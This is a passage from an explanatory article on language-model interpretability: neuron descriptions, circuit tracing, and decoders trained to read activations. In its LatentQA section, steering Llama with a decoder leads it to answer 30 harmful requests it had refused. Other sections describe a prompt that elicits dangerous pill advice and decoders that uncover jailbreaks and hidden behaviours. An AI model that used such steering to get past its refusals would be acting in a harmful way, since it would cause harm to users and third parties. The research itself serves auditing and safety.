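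Transluce improved the explainer in a similar way. It fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, so that the model would more often write a good description on the first try. Fifty samples from the tuned model were about as good as 150 from the original. The tuned model wrote the descriptions in the published database, generating 25 candidates for each direction of each neuron. Transluce then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer on the winning descriptions for 8,000 neurons. This model scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-4o-mini, and because its weights were open, outsiders could use it to describe neurons without paying OpenAI.

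### Scores and costs

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert, who co-wrote the report, had scored highest of four people in a trial. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts. The simulator had also learned from machine-written descriptions, which might have made it better at using them, so the team repeated the comparison with an untuned Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator. Both scores fell, but the automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 to the expert's 0.34.

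The result is therefore not just a product of the tuned simulator, but it still relies on language models to assess which descriptions help language models. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may have learned associations between words and activations that a person wouldn't recognise. If so, choosing the best of 25 descriptions would favour those that exploit these associations. Chen's warning about simulators that only distinguish active passages from inactive ones may also apply.

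The report shows that the Llama explainer beat GPT-4o-mini, but not that it would beat the much larger GPT-4, which OpenAI had used in 2023. Transluce's scores for most layers are around 0.5 or higher and OpenAI's are mostly near zero, but they are not directly comparable because the two projects used different subject models, texts and simulators.

Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 and simulation cost $5,174, or about 4.6 cents per neuron in total. At that rate, describing a million neurons would cost about $46,000, far more than with EleutherAI's one-shot method. Much of the difference comes from writing and scoring 50 candidate descriptions for every neuron.

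These scores and prices are now out of date. Newer explainers revise their descriptions based on how well those descriptions predict activations. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, splits a neuron's behaviour into distinct meanings and refines a description of each, on the grounds that a single description of a polysemantic neuron is bound to be vague. Transluce has moved towards activation decoders, which answer questions about a particular activation and don't need a label for every neuron. In August 2026, it published a report on scaling these decoders to models with trillions of parameters.

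### Monitor

Transluce built the descriptions partly for Monitor, an interface it released the same day. A user chats with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and asks which neurons were involved in an answer. Monitor retrieves their descriptions, and an AI model that Transluce calls a linter groups related neurons into clusters. The user can then strengthen or suppress a cluster and have Llama answer again. Without the descriptions, the user would have to choose among hundreds of thousands of neurons identified only by number.

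A commenter on Transluce's launch letter described asking Llama "How many rs are in berry?" and getting the answer zero. Monitor displayed clusters of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities. "Rs" is a common abbreviation for rupees, so the model may have been treating the letters as money. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

The example shows that someone outside Transluce could form a hypothesis about an error and test it by intervening on the model, without writing code. The change in the answer is evidence that the neurons affected this response, but it doesn't establish that Llama had confused letters with rupees. If the model was close to answering "two" anyway, suppressing as many unrelated neurons might have worked just as well. The edit could also have made "two" more likely whatever the word was. Asking about "bread", which has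 one r, would help test that, as would asking about other letters and words.

The commenter compared this fix to one for a better-known mistake, in which Llama answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Choi and colleagues report that Monitor's users found "bible" neurons active on text unrelated to the Bible. Such neurons could plausibly cause this mistake, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. But a very different intervention can also correct it. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that the same Llama model made the mistake when the prompt was formatted as a question and answer, but not in a simpler format. Sandoval took the output of layer 10's attention, which moves information between tokens, from the simpler prompt and inserted it into the model's run on the failing one. The model then answered correctly in all 1,000 trials.

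That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sandoval repeated one question at a setting that makes the model choose its most likely token each time. Of the five pairs of decimals in the study, two produced the error, and the fix worked on only one of those two. Still, one success is enough to show that a working fix doesn't identify a unique cause. An error may depend on a long chain of steps, and changing any of them could correct the answer.

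Another weakness of Monitor is that its descriptions come from the passages where each neuron is most active. Choi and colleagues noticed that some of the neurons that mattered most to a response were only moderately active. In such cases, Monitor displays a description that nobody has tested at that level of activation. The team also found that the linter sometimes failed to produce informative clusters.

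### Training a model to explain itself

An explainer of this kind reads text that activates a neuron. It never receives the neuron's own representation inside the model. In November 2025, Transluce and MIT researchers tried supplying that representation directly, to a copy of the subject model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models on three kinds of question, each with answers from an existing interpretability method:

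- **What activates a feature?** The explainer receives the feature's direction, a list of numbers, in place of an ordinary word in its prompt. The training answers are descriptions from Neuronpedia.
- **What would happen if part of an activation changed?** The researchers ran the subject model on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", inserted activations from the same prompt about Rome, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. This procedure is called activation patching.
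- **What would happen without part of the input?** The researchers added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, removed it, and recorded the new answer.

The answers to the last two kinds of question are correct by construction because they come from experiments on the subject model. The feature descriptions are less reliable because another language model wrote them. When the researchers examined 100 outputs that an automatic judge had scored zero, only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer. In about 44%, the Neuronpedia label was wrong or ambiguous. For example, one feature activates on phrases like "rather than", but its label was about technical terms and algorithms. The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts.

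To find out whether models explain themselves best, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions about each of the two models. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right:

| Question and subject model | Explainer is the subject model | Explainer is the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 |
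| Activation patching, Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Removing a hint, Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Removing a hint, Llama | 63.8 | 56.7 |

The two models are about the same size, and each explained itself better than the other model explained it, so a general difference in ability can't account for the result. The training was necessary, though. Without it, Qwen got only 5% of the patching questions and 9% of the hint questions about itself exactly right.

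### Is this privileged access?

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to privileged access, which they define as a model's ability, once trained, to explain its own computations more accurately than other models trained for the same task. The table is good evidence of privileged access in that sense. But the term also suggests that a model can observe its own workings in a way no outsider can, which is a stronger claim. The paper's other results mostly support a simpler explanation.

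In the toy model from earlier, cats were (1, 0) and contracts were (0, 1). Suppose a second model contains just as much information about both but has its neurons in the opposite order. If a researcher inserts the first model's cat vector into the second, the second will treat it as contracts. A rule that translates between the models by swapping the two numbers would make the second much more accurate.

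The results for feature descriptions fit this account. Here the subject model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers also tested the explainers on whole activations, which they hadn't trained on:

| Explainer | Match with feature labels, out of 100 | Simulation score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the subject model | 76.2 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 0.47 |
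| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with an untrained translation | 63.9 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 0.34 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.39 |

Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar activations, explained Llama 3.1 as well as Llama 3.1 explained itself, so a close relative shares the subject model's advantage. The larger Llama 3.1 70B improved greatly when it started with a linear map that converted the smaller model's activations into approximations of its own. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the chat-tuned version explained the base model much better than the base model explained itself (57% against 43%).

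The explainer seems mostly to translate a feature's direction into words rather than follow how the model uses the feature. When the researchers gave it the wrong layer number, about 75% of the tokens in its description stayed the same. A description based on how the model uses the feature ought to depend more on the layer.

Part of the advantage in the patching experiments doesn't come from reading the activation. When Li and colleagues withheld the inserted activation during training, Qwen still got 59.9% of the questions about itself exactly right, compared with 64.0% when it had the activation. Llama got 54.1% with the activation. A copy of Qwen shares Qwen's knowledge and habits, which helps it guess what Qwen would answer. The hint questions involve no inserted activation either, so the same familiarity could explain the large gap there. This familiarity doesn't require the model to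 inspect its own computation, though one could still call it self-knowledge.

Later studies disagree on whether even this advantage is reliable. In *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The behaviours came from realistic conversations, and a typical question was whether renaming a function's parameters would stop the model from misdescribing what the function returns. Each model learned from 23,944 examples of either its own behaviour or the other model's, and neither was better at predicting itself.

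The researchers aren't sure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that models may need more data to show an advantage when they have a wider range of behaviours to learn. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' ordinary explanations of their answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger. That study compared explanations only from models that had given the same answer, but such models may still have different habits. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

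Starting from a copy of the subject model has a practical advantage however this question is settled. With 0.8% of the training features, about 1,000 per layer, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final performance at describing its own features and activations, depending on the measure. Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its final performance, which was lower than Llama's. Good labels are expensive, so needing fewer of them is a large saving. But the method requires the model's weights, so only the lab, or someone it gives access to, can use it on a closed model.

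### When a neuron activates and what it does

Like OpenAI's descriptions, Transluce's can predict when a neuron activates without describing its effect on the model's output. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their simulator scores descriptions only on how well they predict activations, so better explainers and more candidate descriptions can't solve the problem. Testing a neuron's effect can take little compute. For example, multiplying its output weights by the model's vocabulary matrix shows which tokens it directly promotes.

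Monitor addresses part of the objection, because users can suppress a cluster of neurons to test whether it has an effect. But the cluster's description doesn't include that effect, so a user who learns that neurons labelled "currency" changed an answer about letters still has to work out how. Activation patching goes further by training the explainer to predict the result of an intervention. However, Li and colleagues patched blocks of eight or nine layers at once, on short factual prompts with a list of possible answers. An explainer that does well on these questions has learned how large parts of the model affect one kind of answer, but not what a single neuron contributes.

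The missing information matters in practice. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the subject model's behaviour. Letting Claude also look up the most active sparse autoencoder features at chosen tokens, with their descriptions, didn't improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The study's two other tools, which turn activations into text, didn't help either. Their outputs usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them.

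The study used features rather than Transluce's neurons, and it barred Claude from the kind of intervention on the model that Monitor is designed for. It therefore tested descriptions alone, and they were of little use for predicting what would change the model's behaviour. Nine days after the self-explanation report, Transluce published work that addresses this gap by tracing how neurons affect one another and the model's answer.

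## Tracing circuits through neurons

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for one of its behaviours. Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are units inside the model, such as neurons or features, and whose edges show how strongly each unit affects later ones. A neuron that matters on two tokens appears as two nodes, because it may play a different role on each. The nodes also change from prompt to prompt, so a circuit explains one answer or one narrow task, not the whole model.

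### Estimating a neuron's effect

The direct way to find out whether a neuron matters is to change its activation, run the model again and check the answer. Doing this for hundreds of thousands of neurons on every prompt would take too long. Attribution estimates all the effects together from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper that Transluce first released in November 2025, compare a prompt $x$ with a slightly different prompt $x'$:

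$$\text{Attribution}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the quantity to explain, such as the model's raw score (its logit) for "are" as the next token minus its logit for "is". If a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to $m$, its attribution is 1.

The estimate is inaccurate where the model's response is curved. Llama's MLP layers use a function that multiplies its input $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. When $z$ is 2, the output is about 1.76, but multiplying the input by the gradient gives 2.18. The usual remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient at several points along the curve, which took ten backward passes through the model in Transluce's tests. Transluce instead used RelP, which another group developed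 at the same time. RelP holds $\sigma(z)$ fixed at its value for the current prompt, 0.88, so the estimate is 2 × 0.88, or 1.76. It also freezes the attention weights and the normalisation steps, and it needs only one backward pass. The researchers use the frozen model only to choose the circuit, then test that circuit on the original model.

### Why the labs traced features

Polysemantic neurons looked like poor nodes for a circuit. If a neuron activates on both cats and rain, finding it in a circuit doesn't show which of the two mattered. The evidence against neurons also seemed strong. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, that the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). A zero meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

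Anthropic also theorized about why this happened, arguing on its interpretability site, Transformer Circuits Thread, that a model can learn to store more features than it has neurons if each feature is rarely needed. Researchers would then have to recover the features before tracing circuits. In 2025, Anthropic recovered features from Claude Haiku with cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. It released open-source tools for the method, and Neuronpedia credits it with spending significant time helping other organizations use them.

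Some of this trust in learned features was justified, since EleutherAI's pipeline described them much more accurately than neurons. But a dictionary only approximates the model, so a circuit built from features also contains error terms that nobody can interpret. Training the dictionary also takes computation, and using dictionaries to follow a model through training takes more. Arora and colleagues also noticed that Anthropic's methods paper had tested neurons selected by how active they were, but hadn't reported what happened when neurons replaced features in its gradient-based tracing.

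### How many neurons a circuit needs

Arora and colleagues made their main comparison on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. To continue "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to choose "have" over "has" to agree with the subject, "secretaries". The researchers traced circuits on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs.

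To test a circuit, they held everything outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a model with every node held at its average. Suppose the gap between the right and wrong verbs is 4 logits in the full model, 0 in the averaged model and 3.6 in the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, holding the circuit's nodes at their averages and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the gap should disappear.

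Earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they used each MLP layer's outputs, in which the neurons are already mixed together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than sparse autoencoder features did with Integrated Gradients, but RelP closed the gap, and about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests.

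The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Verb agreement is a simple task, and the features came from one family of sparse autoencoders, Llama Scope, rather than from the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic had used. Understanding a circuit of 200 neurons also depends on how well we can interpret its individual neurons. The connections between neurons are even harder to interpret. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed edges instead, they had to keep about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read.

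### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then examined how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Anthropic had already studied with cross-layer transcoders. Anthropic found that the model it studied first recalled Texas and then its capital, Austin. Arora and colleagues used attribution to pick out 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama. They read Transluce's 2024 descriptions of these neurons and chose 23 that seemed especially meaningful. Six were about capitals, six about states, two about Dallas and two about Texas. Four appeared to push the model towards naming a capital, and three towards saying "Austin".

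These are the same six groups that Anthropic found in a different model, using different units. The match is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers knew which groups to look for and left out 234 neurons. Some labels are also loose. One "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston, and one "Austin" neuron is described as "words ending in 'un'".

Changing the neurons' activations gave better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", usually in the way the group's label suggested. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for instance, Llama named another state's capital. On most of the 50 questions in the dataset, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. That neuron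 seems to help the model take the second step, from Texas to Austin.

### ADAG

A person still had to select and group the neurons in the Texas circuit. In April 2026, the same four researchers automated this work in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026). Their system, Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs, traces circuits over a set of prompts, groups the neurons and writes a description of each group. The code is public.

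For each neuron on each prompt, ADAG measures how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron promoted or suppressed each likely next token. These measurements replace the usual lists of passages that strongly activate a neuron. This matters because a neuron's causes and effects can be far from the token where it activates. In a sample of 128 neurons from each layer of Llama, the eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers.

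To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the similarity of their inputs, $s_{\text{in}}$, and of their outputs, $s_{\text{out}}$, sets any negative value to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2\,s_{\text{in}}\,s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}}$$

Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 get a combined score of 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions get zero. A clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into as many groups as the user chooses. On the capitals questions, at most 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods.

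Transluce's 2024 explainer writes a description of what activates each group, and the accompanying simulator tests it. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes and tests a description of the group's effect on the next token, which Transluce's earlier descriptions did not cover. ADAG keeps the best of several candidates, and Claude Opus 4.6 combines the two descriptions into a short label.

On eight hand-picked groups from the Texas circuit, ADAG's descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average and a human expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, ADAG's descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. However, ADAG had 20 attempts at each description, and the same simulator selected the best attempt and scored it.

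The full system produced much the same account of the Dallas question without a person choosing the neurons. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" made Llama answer "Texas". Most of the 64 groups had little effect when switched off individually.

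Arora and colleagues also tried ADAG on a safety problem. Transluce had earlier found a prompt that sometimes made Llama give dangerous advice about leftover pills. In the prompt, the user complains of having received "ridiculous" advice and claims to be in a hurry. ADAG traced about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then switched groups off or doubled their activations, generating 50 answers each time. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful.

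| Group label | Neurons | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The top two rows are impressive, since such small groups of neurons nearly control whether Llama gives harmful advice. The "redirect" group activates on the word "pills", and the "ridiculous" group activates on the word "ridiculous" in the complaint. But the last two labels imply the opposite of what the groups do. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, although the label would lead a reader to expect more of them. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made harmful answers rarer, but it doubled them. ADAG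 can find groups of neurons that matter, but a user still has to intervene on the model to find out what a group does.

Features can have the same problem as neurons. In May 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described sets of three to five features that had similar standard descriptions, but only one in each set changed the model's answer when suppressed. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features appeared to be about blue.

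### Goodfire's case for neurons

By late 2026, researchers at Goodfire were making a much broader claim. Cammarata, who had proposed the GPT-4 neuron project at OpenAI, argued that he and others had misread the classic evidence for superposition, the idea that models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He argued that most neurons that look polysemantic began by detecting one idea and came to detect related ones. He gives the example of a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

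Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job. Even so, they are far higher than the 2023 figure from the OpenAI project, which by his most generous measure found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

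A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested some of this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

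Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions. Putting back activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair, for the neuron's strong activations.
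- **Writing new text.** Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative because it measures an effect on the model. The detection score has the same weakness as EleutherAI's early ones, which is that random text makes the test easy. The simulation test, however, covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these account for most of the effect on the model, and their ablation results support that for this model.

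It may be less true of other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Goodfire's model had kept 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen experts. Google's Gemma 3 models, which have no separate experts, needed between 37.9% for the smallest and 21.5% for the largest. The share fell with size, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. This suggests that a full account of a large model's output would involve a great many neurons, which is consistent with Transluce's figure of 200 for a single grammatical choice. In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the labs knows whether Goodfire's results apply to models with unpublished architectures, although some of the results probably do.

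### Anthropic researchers return to neurons

On 23 November 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme and a colleague at the company published a pair of posts on the same question. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same each time. Transluce's description of when this neuron activates doesn't include "John".

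*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. It used neurons to detect harmful text without training anything. They generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons are therefore most attractive when nobody has labelled examples, such as when an auditor is looking for unknown behaviours. A trained classifier is probably a better detector when good examples are already available.

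There are still good reasons to use learned features. When a model spreads a concept over many neurons, the concept will be easier to find in a dictionary, and cross-layer transcoders can simplify a circuit by replacing similar steps in several layers with one feature. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, were both less complete and harder to interpret than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata would presumably reply that newer architectures have made neurons cleaner, and both findings could be right. The two kinds of unit may also overlap more than the debate implies. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

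### Did the later work build on Transluce?

Transluce published its circuit result almost a year before Goodfire's essay, but the citations give little sign that it prompted the later work. Tigges and colleagues cite "Arora & Wu, 2025", almost certainly the Transluce report, among eight works that continued to study neurons after much of the field had moved to learned features, without singling it out. Cammarata says he got there through months of his own work on image models and by re-examining circuits he had studied with Chris Olah in 2019. Shone and Dunlap used Transluce's 2024 neuron descriptions, but in the John example those descriptions illustrate what earlier methods missed.

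*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives more direct credit, citing Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits are sparse in neurons as part of its case for studying neuron activations. Others had studied neurons before Transluce, and Arora and colleagues cite work on MLP activations from 2023, some of it by Anthropic. They added a fair comparison between neurons and learned features in circuit tracing, and released code that lets outsiders trace an open-weight model without first training a dictionary.

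## Models trained to answer questions about activations

A person reading a circuit or a list of neuron descriptions has to piece together many small parts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation for one token at one layer is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the answer to a question such as "Does the model take this user for a child?" may depend on any combination of them. Since late 2024, several groups have trained language models to take activations as input and answer such questions in words. Users can ask these activation decoders any question, while a neuron description covers only what makes that neuron activate.

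The first versions of this idea used models that hadn't been trained to read activations. Patchscopes, a 2024 method from Google researchers, inserts an activation from the subject model into the prompt of a second copy, for example in place of the country name after "The official currency of". The copy then completes the sentence. The results were erratic because a language model normally takes word embeddings as input, and an activation from a middle layer is quite different. Training the copy to read activations reduces the mismatch, but Barez and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how well the learned translation generalizes to new cases.

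### LatentQA

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, made this training the centre of the method. All three worked at UC Berkeley, and Steinhardt had launched Transluce seven weeks before the paper appeared. Their subject model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the decoder started as a copy of it. They recorded the subject's activations at layer 15 for each token of a text, inserted them at the decoder's first layer as if they were words, and added a question in ordinary text. Training then adjusted the decoder's parameters $\theta$ to make the correct answer more likely:

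$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{activations}, \text{question})\right]$$

Correct answers for training are hard to find because nobody has a list of what activations mean. The researchers therefore gave the subject model instructions whose effects they knew. For example, they put "Imagine you are a pirate" before "What color is the sky?", and Llama answered "It be blue, matey". The matching training question was "How will the assistant speak?", with the answer "Like a pirate". OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, dialogues and questions. The version Pan and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine learning conference ICLR used 16,732 items: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about information in the prompt.

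A decoder that received the activations for the word "pirate" could pass this test by repeating the word. The researchers therefore withheld the instruction's activations in part of the training data and supplied only those for the question about the sky. The question's activations still carry traces of the instruction, because attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones.

In the main test, Llama played one of 25 scientists, assigned in a hidden system prompt. The decoder received only the activations for the user's messages, while GPT-4 read both the messages and the replies. The decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often. In one dialogue, Llama hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. GPT-4 couldn't tell which it was, but the decoder gave details that pointed to Shannon, the correct answer. This is an advantage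 over reading the conversation, but an auditor who has a model's activations can normally read its system prompt too.

Pan and colleagues also used the decoder to steer the subject model, Llama. They chose an answer, such as "a rogue biologist" or "a rogue hacker", and adjusted Llama's parameters until the decoder gave it. Llama then answered all 30 harmful requests in a test set, all of which it had previously refused. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may confabulate, giving fluent answers that aren't true of the subject. They cite the steering results and the high test scores as reasons to trust it. The steering results are the better reason because they connect the decoder's answers to Llama's behavior. Later work undermined the argument from test scores.

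### What a model believes about its user

Transluce first applied the approach to a specific safety problem in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 25 November 2025). The paper starts from the observation that assistants form beliefs about their users, and that these beliefs can distort the assistants' behaviour. A belief here is information about the user that the model's activations carry and that can affect its answers. For instance, a model might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's unfounded fears.

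The team built datasets for identifying such beliefs and trained decoders to extract them. The decoders did better than the obvious baseline of asking the model directly about its beliefs, and they also worked in contexts that differed from the training data. Most usefully, their answers predicted how the model would behave after targeted edits to its internals, including edits to circuits like the ones in Transluce's neuron work. This is evidence that the decoders report information that influences the model's replies, rather than facts about the user that are present in the activations but have no effect.

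However, the decoders have a narrow purpose. A decoder for beliefs about users has not been shown to find a hidden goal or a secret instruction. Transluce's next project and a separate one involving Anthropic were both meant to be more general.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

A LatentQA decoder receives thousands of numbers for every token, and a user can't tell which of them led to an answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, published by Transluce on 18 December, put a short list of concepts between the activations and the answer. An encoder reads an activation $h$ and gives every concept in a learned dictionary a score. Only the $k$ highest scores survive, and the decoder receives those and nothing else about the activation:

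$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(Wh), \qquad \max_{W,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid z)\right]$$

Here $W$ is the encoder's matrix, $z$ is the short list, $\theta$ stands for the decoder's parameters and $y$ is the text that comes next. Suppose a user disguises a request for bomb-making instructions as a story, and the encoder gives "explosives" a score of 4.1, "violence" 2.7, "fiction" 0.9 and "weather" 0.1. With $k = 2$, the decoder receives "explosives" and "violence" but not "fiction", which would have indicated the disguise. A larger $k$ would preserve more information but give a person more to check.

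Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder and decoder learn together to predict text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, so nobody has to write questions and answers. In the second, the decoder learns to answer questions about the subject model's behaviour. *Predictive Concept Decoders* stresses that the encoder never receives the question. The encoder therefore can't tailor its concepts to one question and has to learn a list that is useful for many.

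The encoder of a Predictive Concept Decoder resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, but it keeps a concept only if the concept helps to predict text. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the activation, so many of its features may capture patterns that have little effect on the output. A description pipeline like those covered earlier gives each concept the decoder keeps a readable label.

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay from the same month, Steinhardt (2025) explains the reasoning behind the design. The idea is to choose a task that requires understanding a model, train an assistant on it with a lot of data, and build in a way for people to extract what the assistant has learned. The designers of agents such as MAIA instead decide in advance how the agent should form and test hypotheses. Huang, Choi and colleagues report that their decoders became more accurate and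 more interpretable with more training. The decoders also revealed information that the subject models hid or failed to report, including jailbreaks, secret hints and concepts that the researchers had implanted.

The list makes a confabulated answer easier to catch. If the decoder's answer is about explosives but the only active concepts are about baking, there is reason to doubt the answer. However, this check is only as reliable as the concept labels, and both EleutherAI's and Transluce's labels are often wrong. The list also doesn't stop the decoder from guessing. Any capable language model could guess from the concept "explosives" alone that the user had made a dangerous request.

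### Activation Oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025), also published in December 2025, extended LatentQA in a different direction, keeping its direct connection between activations and decoder but using a much wider range of training data. None of the authors worked at Transluce. Adam Karvonen was in the MATS programme and at Truthful AI, a research group led by Owain Evans. Evans supervised the project with Samuel Marks of Anthropic, and three other Anthropic researchers ran the experiments on Claude. The remaining authors came from Truthful AI, MATS and universities in Switzerland, France and the United States. Anthropic also published the work on its alignment site.

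An Activation Oracle is again a copy of the subject model with extra training, this time on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about system prompts**, taken from LatentQA.
- **Yes-or-no questions**, which the team made from seven existing classification datasets. The oracle might receive activations from a film review and have to judge whether the review is positive.
- **Predicting nearby text.** The oracle receives the activations for between 1 and 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

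Any text can supply examples of the last kind, so they take almost no effort to collect. The whole training run took the equivalent of 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The method of inserting activations also changed. LatentQA had replaced the decoder's own values with the subject's. When Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tried this, the size of the values grew excessively during training. They instead add the subject's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token, after the second layer:

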